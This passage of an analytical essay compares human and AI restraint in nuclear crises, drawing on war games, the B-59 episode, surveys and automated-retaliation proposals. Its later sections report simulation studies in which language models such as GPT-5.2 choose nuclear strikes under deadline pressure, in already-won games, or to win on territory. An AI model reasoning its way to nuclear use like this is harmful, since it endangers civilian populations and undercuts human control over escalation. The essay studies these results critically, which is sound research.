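The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. One game's designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and low-risk as possible, but the "policy makers" still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. In a 1972 game, none of the players, military or civilian, saw any real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced.

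But their reasons complicate the restraint argument, because most are calculations that software could also make, such as weighing the risk of retaliation or the usefulness of a conventional strike. Ludvik concludes that most policymakers of the period can hardly have shared a nuclear taboo.

Players may also have had moral feelings that they did not express in a military debriefing. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) looks at games that RAND staff played in the 1950s. Many of the staff had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few theorized about nuclear war lightly. Someone who finds mass killing abhorrent might well call it "impractical" when talking to colleagues, because that argument is more likely to persuade them.

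The records have other weaknesses. Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable, and he notes that some scenarios may never have given players much cause to consider nuclear weapons. One is described only as a "Poland crisis". Players also knew that nobody would die. Still, during the Cuban missile crisis, an official who had taken part in similar games not long before remarked how realistic they had been.

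### The submarine B-59

The missile crisis also produced the most famous story of one person refusing to use a nuclear weapon. On October 27, 1962, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The American crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was extremely hot inside, its batteries were low, and its officers had no contact with Moscow.

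Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and furiously ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. He then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who happened to be on board. Savitsky calmed down and surfaced the submarine.

Orlov described a consultation rather than the vote in the popular version, where three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. Other veterans of the mission doubted that Savitsky had come close to firing. In 1997, Arkhipov emphasized a different moment, after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired nearby. He thought a captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack.

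We therefore cannot tell whether Arkhipov prevented a nuclear attack, helped an angry captain calm down, or was only present when the captain controlled himself. Orlov's account supports having a second person nearby with enough standing to question the first. It also shows how little restraint a captain might have after days of heat and exhaustion, since Orlov says the captain's first reaction was to prepare the weapon.

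### Public support for nuclear strikes

Survey experiments let researchers vary the circumstances and see what changes people's minds. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) measured how strongly Americans object to nuclear use. They found only a weak aversion and few signs that people regarded nuclear use as unthinkable. Opinions depended mostly on whether a nuclear weapon would work better than the alternatives.

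Two of the researchers then built a scenario that resembled Truman's. According to Stanford News (2017), in July 2015 they asked a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary war that began when Iran attacked a US warship. The president could send troops to march on Tehran or use a nuclear weapon to end the war. The invasion would kill about 20,000 Americans.

At a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that 60% of respondents approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60% approved of one that would kill 2 million. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) conclude that Americans have not developed a moral taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing civilians.

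Public support for a new nuclear strike was a surprise because approval of the 1945 bombings had fallen so far. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 85% of Americans supported Truman's decision just after the war and 45% did in 2015. Americans apparently find it easier to disapprove of a past bombing than to give up a new one that would save American soldiers.

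Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, used the same Iranian scenario to test what makes people more or less willing to choose a nuclear strike. They surveyed 2,957 American adults online in 2024, using fourteen versions of it. Expected American deaths in the ground war ranged from 100 to 40,000, though one pair of versions did not mention them. The nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. In every version, the United States would win the war with or without the nuclear strike.

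About 70% of the answers favored continuing the ground war. But support for the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8% when the story did not mention American deaths to 50% when it included a forecast of 40,000 American deaths. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers.

These figures are lower than Sagan and Valentino's partly because the questions differ. Approving of a strike that a president has ordered is easier than choosing one yourself. The samples differ too, so the gap does not show that Americans became more cautious between 2015 and 2024.

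It is also unclear how much such surveys reveal about leaders. Pauly found that the senior players in his games were much more cautious than Stanford students who played similar games in the 1960s. Survey stories also promise results that no adviser could guarantee, such as the end of the war and no more American deaths. *Politically Unthinkable* similarly argues that strategists' scenarios tend to leave out the political difficulty of crossing the nuclear threshold.

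However, the officials in Pauly's games had lived through the Second World War, unlike present leaders. Slovic and colleagues think that fading memories of Hiroshima have made nuclear use easier to contemplate. Their survey cannot test this because it was not repeated over time.

### Psychic numbing

In the 2024 survey, making the strike twenty times deadlier had little effect. Across all versions, 31.6% of respondents chose the strike when it would kill 100,000 people, and 27.6% chose it when it would kill 2 million. Psychologists call this loss of feeling as the number of victims grows "psychic numbing".

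Suppose, as an illustration, that the distress people feel grows with the square root of the number of deaths. Then 100,000 deaths cause about 316 times as much distress as one death, and 2 million cause about 1,414 times as much. The larger strike kills twenty times as many people but feels only about four and a half times as bad. Real feelings may level off sooner or even decline as the numbers grow.

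Slovic and colleagues tested one consequence of this idea with two versions of the story. The strike would cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero in one version and from 20,000 to 12,000 in the other. Both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers, but the second received less support. Saving everyone feels more valuable than saving the same number out of a larger group.

Numbing weakens the restraint reason where it matters most. A person who would never kill a stranger may feel little more about 2 million deaths than about 100,000. Fisher tried to overcome this numbing by proposing that the president must kill one volunteer before using nuclear weapons.

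The options offered affect people's choices too. After their first answer, respondents saw both nuclear strikes alongside the ground war and chose again.

| First choice offered | Chose a strike at first | Chose the smaller strike when shown both | Chose the larger strike when shown both | Total for a strike when shown both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground war or a strike killing 100,000 | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
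| Ground war or a strike killing 2 million | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, 169 switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. One called it "kind of like a bargain". Some of this switching is reasonable, since killing 100,000 people is less bad than killing 2 million, and a person could consistently accept one and reject the other. But total support was higher in this group than among people who had seen the smaller strike first, which suggests that the comparison made the smaller strike look better.

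Seeing the two strikes together had the opposite effect on a few respondents, leading 59 who had chosen a strike to switch to the ground war.

### Anger and revenge

Lin's case for human judgment appeals to wisdom, compassion and mercy, but people also make decisions in anger. In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott asked civilians and members of the military how they would feel after an imagined attack on the United States. In the military sample, 89% expected to feel high levels of anger and only 29% expected high levels of fear.

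The difference matters because frightened people tend to overestimate risks and avoid them, while angry people underestimate risks and take more of them. A president surrounded by angry advisers might therefore hear that escalation is safer than it is. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the three researchers do not give the sample size or explain how they chose the sample, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

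Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) recounts a 1983 game in which the players became genuinely angry, even though nothing real was at stake. Imaginary casualties had already exceeded those of the Second World War, and neither side would consider surrender. Their behavior was quite different from the caution in Pauly's records, perhaps because they were already deep in a simulated war.

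Some people are also much more inclined to punish than others. Slovic and colleagues asked respondents about eight attitudes, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held none or one. More than 40% of this punitive group would use a nuclear weapon to save 100 soldiers. Several of the eight questions, such as those on guns and abortion, measure political views as much as a wish to punish, so "punitive" is a somewhat imprecise label.

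Some people also see revenge as morally right. About 65% of those who supported a strike considered their choice virtuous, close to the 70% among those who chose the ground war both times. A state that keeps a human in the decision because people have moral feelings must accept that those feelings sometimes lead people to favor killing.

When a president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, much depends on who the president is. When The New York Times asked Donald Trump whether anything could limit his power in the world, he answered, "My own morality. My own mind." Post and his colleagues consider this answer blunt but typical of nuclear decision-making, since the world has always relied on leaders to stay calm.

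### The conditions for restraint

This evidence suggests that people can refrain from using nuclear weapons, but not reliably. Their restraint depends on what they understand, how much time and what other options they have, and who is with them.

Before leaders show restraint, they have to grasp what a nuclear weapon would do. Truman apparently recoiled only after he learned what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. After Nixon received a briefing, including a test exercise, on the American nuclear war plan, his chief of staff wrote in his diary that Nixon "obviously worries about the lightly tossed-about millions of deaths", according to the Star Tribune. Kissinger became convinced that Nixon would never order an all-out attack. The effect may not extend to smaller strikes, since Nixon considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

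Post and his colleagues want advisers to describe the human consequences of each option vividly, along with its long-term effects. But the survey suggests that vivid descriptions of dead Americans could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. A briefing meant to encourage restraint would have to make the people a strike would kill as real to the president as the soldiers the strike might save.

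Decision-makers also need time. Truman's order lasted four days, long enough for Japan to surrender. Slovic and colleagues recommend mandatory time for deliberation. They did not vary how long their respondents had to decide, so this advice relies on more general research about emotion and judgment. Anger plausibly fades, though a long crisis can also add new reasons for it.

A leader who sees no alternative to nuclear use is unlikely to hold back for long. Truman used the words "no alternative" about Tokyo. In the Iranian scenario, most people chose the ground war when they knew it would succeed, and in 1991 American commanders were confident of winning with conventional weapons. Restraint would be much harder for a leader facing defeat, and none of the surveys described here tested that case.

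Restraint is more likely if several people can refuse. When Nixon's secretaries of state and defense learned of Duck Hook, they urged him to drop it. If a president and two advisers each had a 30% chance of supporting a strike and decided independently, all three would support it only 2.7% of the time. Real advisers don't decide independently, because they share the same information and anger, and a president chooses many of them for their loyalty. In the worst case, both advisers always agree with the president, and the chance stays at 30%.

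Post, who once trained strike advisers at Strategic Command, says in NTI's *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions* that giving the president sole authority has little benefit when a decision is not urgent. He would at least require the president to consult the cabinet and military advisers before initiating the use of nuclear weapons.

Nearly all the evidence for restraint concerns first use. Launch on warning is different because the leader believes the enemy has already broken the taboo. Tannenwald's norm would not forbid retaliation, and the expected anger in the military survey concerned a similar situation. In Gates's account of the false alarm, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. A leader giving nominal final approval then would have little time, no real alternative and nobody in a position to object. Horror at the consequences might still make the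 leader refuse, but almost everything else in the situation would discourage refusal.

### Options that never reach the president

Some of the strongest examples of restraint happened before any president had to decide. In early 1968, North Vietnamese forces were besieging American marines at Khe Sanh. General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study whether nuclear weapons could help. Officials in Washington quickly shut it down because they feared a leak. President Johnson had made clear that he did not want to face that decision, and he kept asking his generals whether they had enough conventional forces.

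In the 1991 Gulf War, military planners examined some nuclear options, mainly as a response to chemical or biological attack, but Tannenwald found that political leaders never debated them. The regional command's war plans included no nuclear options. When Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked about them, General Colin Powell answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." President George H. W. Bush had decided by the end of 1990 not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons, although his officials kept hinting in public that he might.

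In these cases, restraint worked by keeping nuclear use off the list of serious options. A record of only the strikes that presidents approved or rejected would leave out most of this restraint. The survey results help explain why the list matters, because people who rejected one nuclear strike became more willing to choose another when it was presented beside a worse option.

Leaving options out has drawbacks. Westmoreland thought that even the threat of a few small nuclear weapons might have ended the Vietnam War quickly, and he considered it prudent to study them. Officials who refuse to analyze an option may also not learn why it is bad. Removing one target can also endanger another. In 1945, War Secretary Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to spare Kyoto, the old imperial capital, so planners added Nagasaki as a backup target.

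If restraint works mainly at this stage, it depends on planners, commanders and cabinet members as well as the president. Software that drafted military options could weaken that restraint even if the president still made the final decision. A program told to find every effective way to relieve Khe Sanh might have listed a nuclear strike, which officials in 1968 did not want to see on paper. Its designers could tell it to leave such strikes out, but then the designers would be exercising the restraint, long before the crisis.

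This kind of restraint offers much less protection once a nuclear attack seems to be under way. Planners have already written the options for that case into the black book.

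## Tests of AI models in nuclear crises and of automated threats

The restraint reason compares people with machines, but the archives, surveys and war games cover only people. Since 2024, researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis. The models used nuclear weapons almost always in some tests and almost never in others.

No government has proposed letting a language model order a launch, but models could help write the assessments and options that reach a leader. Much of the American restraint in 1968 and 1991 happened at that stage.

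### Payne's simulated crises

The most widely reported test comes from King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. The models played 21 games against one another or against copies of themselves.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from thirty actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

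In 95% of the games, at least one side reached a limited nuclear strike or an action that Payne ranks higher. Two of those higher actions are threats against cities, so the figure may include a few games without a nuclear explosion. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and a rule that simulated accidents caused the other two cases. Whenever a model took a nuclear step, even an alert, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war.

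The scoring favored escalation. A side won by gaining territory, and on each turn the side that had escalated further gained some. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne lists no penalty for civilian deaths. A model that did well under these rules would not necessarily be indifferent to nuclear war in other settings.

GPT-5.2 also escalated to the level of a nuclear strike much more often when it faced a deadline. In the nine games with no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, it reached that level 17% of the time. In the other twelve, the game ended after 12 to 20 turns and whoever held more territory won, and GPT-5.2 reached that level every time. On the last turn of one game, it wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but concluded that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

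Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the stories that came with them. One story told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Another mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that with the nation's survival at stake, "all options must be considered". Such instructions might push a person toward nuclear use too.

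Payne's first-strike scenario is the closest to launch on warning. Each side read that its intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the enemy was about to attack. In one game, Gemini responded with all-out war on the fourth turn. In another, Claude opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Its reasoning was that another part of the briefing described significant gaps in the intelligence, and that acting on it could start the war a first strike was meant to prevent. Claude later escalated and won, but its first move resembles the response of the duty officers in 1979, who looked for evidence that the display might be wrong.

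Nobody knows how often people would use nuclear weapons in Payne's game, because it had no human players. Payne can compare the models only with history. The officials in Pauly's war games were far more cautious than the models, but they played by different rules.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A second project produced much less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 short scenarios. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. Two experts in international relations wrote the scenarios, and military officers reviewed some of them.

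Seventy-six of the scenarios are about escalation in a crisis. The model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or nuclear force. The remaining scenarios are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to every model five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 responses.

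In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Jensen and his colleagues consider this consistent with the nuclear taboo, but they worry that frequent advice to make nuclear threats could help make them seem normal.

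The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of the prompts the same model sometimes picked a nuclear option and sometimes did not. Some of this variation occurs because language models choose their words partly at random, and the researchers left that randomness on. But a leader's staff would probably see only one answer and might not know that asking again could produce a different one.

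The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added pressure did. Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised a nuclear strike as an option increased the rate by at most eight percentage points. The difference between countries may reflect their actual policies rather than a bias. Some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early, and many answers on China cited its policy of never using them first.

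### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between 95% and 1.9% comes from counting different things. Payne counted games in which either side made at least one nuclear strike. The average game lasted almost sixteen turns, so the two players made about 31 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a strike, 96% of games of that length would include at least one. Even if the chance were 1.9% per choice, 45% of games would include one.

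Strikes were a small share of what Payne's models did. He counts 28 actions at or above the level of a limited strike that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had ended every game with such an action, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 choices, or about 11%. That is still several times the highest rate of nuclear use in the benchmark, so the designs must also explain some of the difference.

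*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a third design, in which launching was always the winning move. Nine models advised a fictional country on the final move of a strategy game. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and a launch would destroy the opponent and win the game at once, without retaliation. The prompt described the country's leaders as expecting to win and did not mention civilians.

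GPT-5.2 took part in all three projects, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Test | The model's task | What it stood to win | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Territory | Reached the level of a nuclear strike in 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Nothing | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers |
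| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game | The game, by launching | Launched in every English run |

In Touchent's test, GPT-5.2 launched even when its side was certain to win anyway. Calling this model restrained or unrestrained in general therefore makes little sense.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, examined what leads AI players to escalate. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries and let the players choose their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, and they avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

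League and Dawson suspect that the escalation comes from the goals written into a game rather than from a tendency in the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have suggested that models escalate because their training texts contain a lot of deterrence theory and coercive strategy but relatively few examples of calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they admit that their results cannot show which explanation is correct. Both could be right, since a model trained on a lot of Cold War strategy may apply it only when someone tells it to win.

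Real leaders have goals, and their advisers know what those goals are. A test that gives models no objective may therefore make them look safer than they would be in a crisis, while a game scored only on territory probably makes them look less safe.

### Models compared with people

Testing whether machines show less restraint than people requires giving both the same crisis. Lamparth and colleagues came close to this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using an imaginary conflict between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts who played, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. But the game had no nuclear options, as Jensen and colleagues point out, and the models are now more than two years old.

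Another early study, Schneider and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), put five models in charge of imaginary nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study is more useful as history than as evidence about current systems.

The models can be roughly compared with the public. In the 2024 survey by Slovic and colleagues, about 30% of Americans chose a nuclear strike on Iran even though the United States would win without one. In Touchent's version of a war already won, GPT-5.2 launched in 100% of its English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The public's rate falls within the models' range. But the comparison may be unfair to the models, because the survey gave the number of civilians who would die and Touchent's prompt did not.

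Even Opus, the most restrained model when its side was level or winning, launched in 90% of its English runs when its side would otherwise lose. The surveys have no human results for comparison in that case.

Touchent also found that some models were less likely to launch when they reasoned in a language other than English. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same English description of a war already won in every run, and it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, which were not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects more of the memory of the 1945 bombings.

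This is mildly encouraging for anyone who thinks only people can share the nuclear taboo, because a model may pick up part of it from human writing. In the main English test, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent can't tell whether the moral words influenced the decision or only accompanied it. The restraint also weakens when the working language changes, which makes it very different from the firm moral norm Tannenwald describes.

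Companies have since released newer models, and there is little good evidence on how they behave in a nuclear crisis. In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) asked five models whether to destroy an enemy missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Despite the title, this question did not involve a nuclear weapon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but it struck in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Opus 5.5, a larger model from the same company, did not show this pattern. If Sonnet's answers carry over to nuclear decisions, its restraint would protect some populations much more than others, as many people's restraint also does.

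Other simulations have produced less alarming results than Payne's. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, describes one set in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects to relying on any of these games for policy. In open-ended games, a language model may both choose a country's moves and describe the results, so it can make escalation look successful. Payne's game avoids this problem because fixed rules decide the outcome of each turn. Matlin would still use such games to look for faults in models that might advise decision-makers, and they seem better suited to that than to predicting a real crisis.

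### The argument that restraint is a weakness

If machines are less reluctant than people to use nuclear weapons, some strategists would see that as an advantage, because an enemy who expects a leader to hold back may decide to attack.

Payne's games illustrate the worry. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player, and it lost all four it played against the other models. Its opponents detected that it rarely carried out its threats, and they kept escalating. However, the scoring rewarded escalation, so any cautious player was likely to do badly.

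The theory behind the argument comes mainly from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car, because the other driver then knows that only one of them can still swerve. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed enemy would probably be suicidal, so the enemy may not believe the threat. Similarly, a leader who gives up the power to back down makes the threat easier to believe.

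Schelling also described a less extreme method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A mountaineer roped to another climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, but he can raise the risk that both will fall by dancing near the edge. Similarly, a state can raise the risk of nuclear war without deciding to start one.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn described an extreme form of commitment, a doomsday machine that would destroy all human life if its computer detected a certain number of nuclear explosions on its owner's territory. An enemy could not hope that the owner would lose heart, because the owner would have no decision left to make. Kahn opposed building such a machine. He used it to show that a threat can be terrifying, cheap and certain but still unacceptable, because a single failure would kill everyone.

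The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) added the best-known objection, that the machine deters nobody if its owner keeps it secret. A real state that announced such a machine would also have trouble convincing its enemies, who could not easily check whether it existed or had a hidden off switch.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a more limited system in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They worried mostly about time. Stealthy cruise missiles, underwater drones and hypersonic weapons, which can maneuver around sensors and defenses, leave less warning of an attack, so an enemy might destroy the American command system before the president could respond. Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" so that any attacker would still expect retaliation.

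Schelling and Kahn worried that a leader would be unwilling to retaliate, while Lowther and McGiffin worried that a leader would be unable to. An automated system might help with both problems, but a state has other ways to make sure it can retaliate, so the two arguments need different answers.

### Whether people believe automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the claim about credibility on people who might have to respond to such a threat. They surveyed two samples of the British public and 117 members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

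Everyone first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read a threat by Putin to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country. In one version of this threat, people would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russian early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Members of the public read one version, and the MPs read both.

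The table shows how the automated threat compared with the one that people would carry out.

| Who answered | Seemed more likely to lead to nuclear use if NATO ignored it? | Made people less willing to ignore it? | Seemed more likely to cause an accidental launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
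| 117 MPs, 2024 | No clear difference | Yes, slightly | No clear difference |

The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the most puzzling. On average, they thought nuclear use about equally likely whether Putin kept the decision (38.5%) or a computer had it (39.1%), but their support for defying him was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a computer, which nobody can reason with. MPs might also find it easier to explain to voters why they backed down if they could point to such an unusual danger.

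The first public survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later surveys omitted that sentence because a real system might include an override. The omission may be why the second public sample was not clearly more willing to back down. If so, automation strengthens a threat most when the leader visibly gives up the power to stop a launch, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

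This is only a partial test of the doomsday machine. In the scenario, Putin used the threat to protect an invasion, whereas Kahn's machine and the American proposal were meant to deter a nuclear attack. A threat to retaliate after being attacked is already easier to believe. Participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government might never know.

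Making a threat of retaliation completely believable may add little if it is already believable enough. Suppose a state would gain 1 if it attacked and its victim did not retaliate, but lose 20 if the victim did. On average, the state would lose by attacking once the chance of retaliation exceeded 1 in 21, or about 5%. If there is already a 38% chance that a human leader would retaliate, raising it to 100% makes no difference to an attacker who calculates this way. Lewis made a similar point when he argued that a threat to do only what is right would be frightening enough. The extra certainty matters only if the attacker is reckless, expects to lose little or believes that the leader will almost certainly hold back.

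### Accidents and forces that survive

An automated system would carry out its threat after a false alarm too. The system in the Estonian scenario would act on the kind of early-warning report that Petrov rejected in 1983. A system that waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory would be much harder to fool, but it would still need to distinguish an all-out attack from one stray missile.

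Selective information could also mislead an automated system. Soviet officials built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. They gave it mostly data that confirmed their fears, and the program contributed to a war scare in 1983.

An enemy might also try to break into the system. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which officers, officials and academics from many countries could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system, and many did. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. An automated system meant to prevent an attack could therefore give an enemy a new reason to attack. The games also show that expert human players do not always show restraint either.

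Against Lowther and McGiffin, a state does not need to retaliate quickly if it can retaliate later. American submarines at sea are hard to find, so an attacker cannot count on destroying them. The harder problem is getting an order to them after an attack on Washington. The United States could spend more on communications that would survive, or arrange for surviving officials to take over, as the Soviet Perimeter system did while keeping people involved in the launch. Shorter warning times strengthen the case for riding out an attack instead of trying to answer it within minutes.

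This reply is less convincing for a state with a few vulnerable missiles and one irreplaceable leader. Such a state might fear that a single strike would destroy its ability to retaliate, and it may be unable to afford a fleet of submarines. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation fits this reasoning. The states with the most to gain from automation may therefore also have the least money to test it.

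AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders are unlikely to accept automation, because politicians have too much confidence in their own judgment to give up the most important decision of their lives. Soviet leaders did stop short of full automation. But a leader could keep the decision in peacetime and switch on an automatic system in a desperate crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they think their results give states some incentive to build them.

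### If a machine held back more than people

Developers can train models to be more cautious. Payne suspects that training in which people rate a model's answers made GPT-5.2 restrained in games without deadlines, but he cannot confirm this because OpenAI keeps the details private. That restraint weakened under deadline pressure, but GPT-5.2 still never chose all-out war. When it ordered a campaign of tactical strikes, it ruled out population centers as targets in its reasoning.

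Suppose a company trained a model that was less willing than any president to launch a nuclear weapon, whatever the deadline, language or country. If restraint matters because it prevents nuclear war, the model's restraint would count in favor of letting it decide. Lin and others could reply that a decision to kill millions should come from someone who feels horror at it. That may be right, but it is closer to the view that a person must take responsibility for the decision, and no longer concerns who is more likely to hold back.

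It would be easier in one respect to establish that such a model was restrained than that a president was, because a model can be put through thousands of simulated crises and a president can't. If a model went through 3,000 independent simulated crises without once recommending a launch it should have refused, its true failure rate in crises of that kind would probably be below 1 in 1,000. But the result would apply only to crises like the simulated ones, and GPT-5.2's record shows how quickly a model's behavior can change with the setup. A president's restraint is just as untested in a real nuclear crisis, although voters and colleagues have usually watched that person make decisions for years.

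A state could use a restrained model without removing any human from the decision by requiring both the president and the model to approve a launch. If the president had a 30% chance of wrongly approving a strike, the model had a 10% chance, and their errors were independent, the chance that both would wrongly approve it would be 3%.

The safeguard would be only as strong as the rules governing its use. If the model gave different answers to the same question, as models did in the benchmark, a president could keep asking until it gave the desired answer. Officials could also retrain or replace it. Presidents can dismiss reluctant advisers too, but they would have to find and persuade many people, some of whom might resign publicly.

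A model that blocked every launch would also block retaliation, and an enemy who learned this might be tempted to attack. A human leader who would never retaliate creates the same problem, but an enemy cannot inspect a leader's mind, while it might steal and test a copy of the model. The model would therefore have to block a first strike or a response to a doubtful warning but allow retaliation after a confirmed attack.

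No test so far has shown that either models or people can reliably exercise restraint in a nuclear crisis. If a model eventually did better than people, a government that cared only about restraint would have no reason to insist on a human decider. The case for one would then have to rest on responsibility, legitimacy or the ability to catch errors.

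## Which reasons a final human approval satisfies

Suppose an AI system combines a country's satellite and radar data, reports with high confidence that 200 missiles are heading for the country's silos, and recommends one retaliatory strike. After the calls and briefings, the leader has four minutes left to launch the country's own missiles before they could be hit. Nobody knows yet whether the warning is true. A human "yes" at this point might satisfy some of the four reasons and do nothing for others, depending partly on what the state arranged beforehand.

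### Five arrangements for one warning

Under nominal final approval, the leader sees only the AI's conclusion and its recommended strike, and everyone on the call expects a yes.

A better-prepared state has officers who judge the raw sensor data before they see the AI's assessment. Its leader can hear their disagreements and choose among several responses. The leader can also wait, because the country's submarines would survive an attack.

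A state could instead require a second official to consent and give that person the same screen and the same four minutes as the leader.

With an automatic rule, nobody decides during the attack. Months earlier, the elected leader ordered a computer to launch whenever the AI's confidence passed a set level.

The bunker arrangement applies after the leadership is lost. Sensors have registered explosions, nobody in the capital answers, and authority has passed to a few duty officers, much as it would have under the Soviet Perimeter system.

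The table rates how fully the people in each arrangement meet what each reason requires. The ratings are judgments, and a state could change several of them by altering the details of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Error-catching | Answerability | Ownership | Formal authorization | Democratic control | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal final approval | Little | Yes | Little | Yes | Little | Little |
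| Independent assessors, and a leader with time and alternatives | Strong | Yes | Strong | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Leader and a second official | Little | Yes, shared | Partial | Yes, if the law requires both | Little | Partial |
| Automatic rule set by an elected leader | None | For the rule | For the rule only | Probably | Little | None |
| Officers in a bunker | Partial | Yes, if anyone survives to ask | Partial | Yes, if delegated | Little | Partial |

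### Checking the warning

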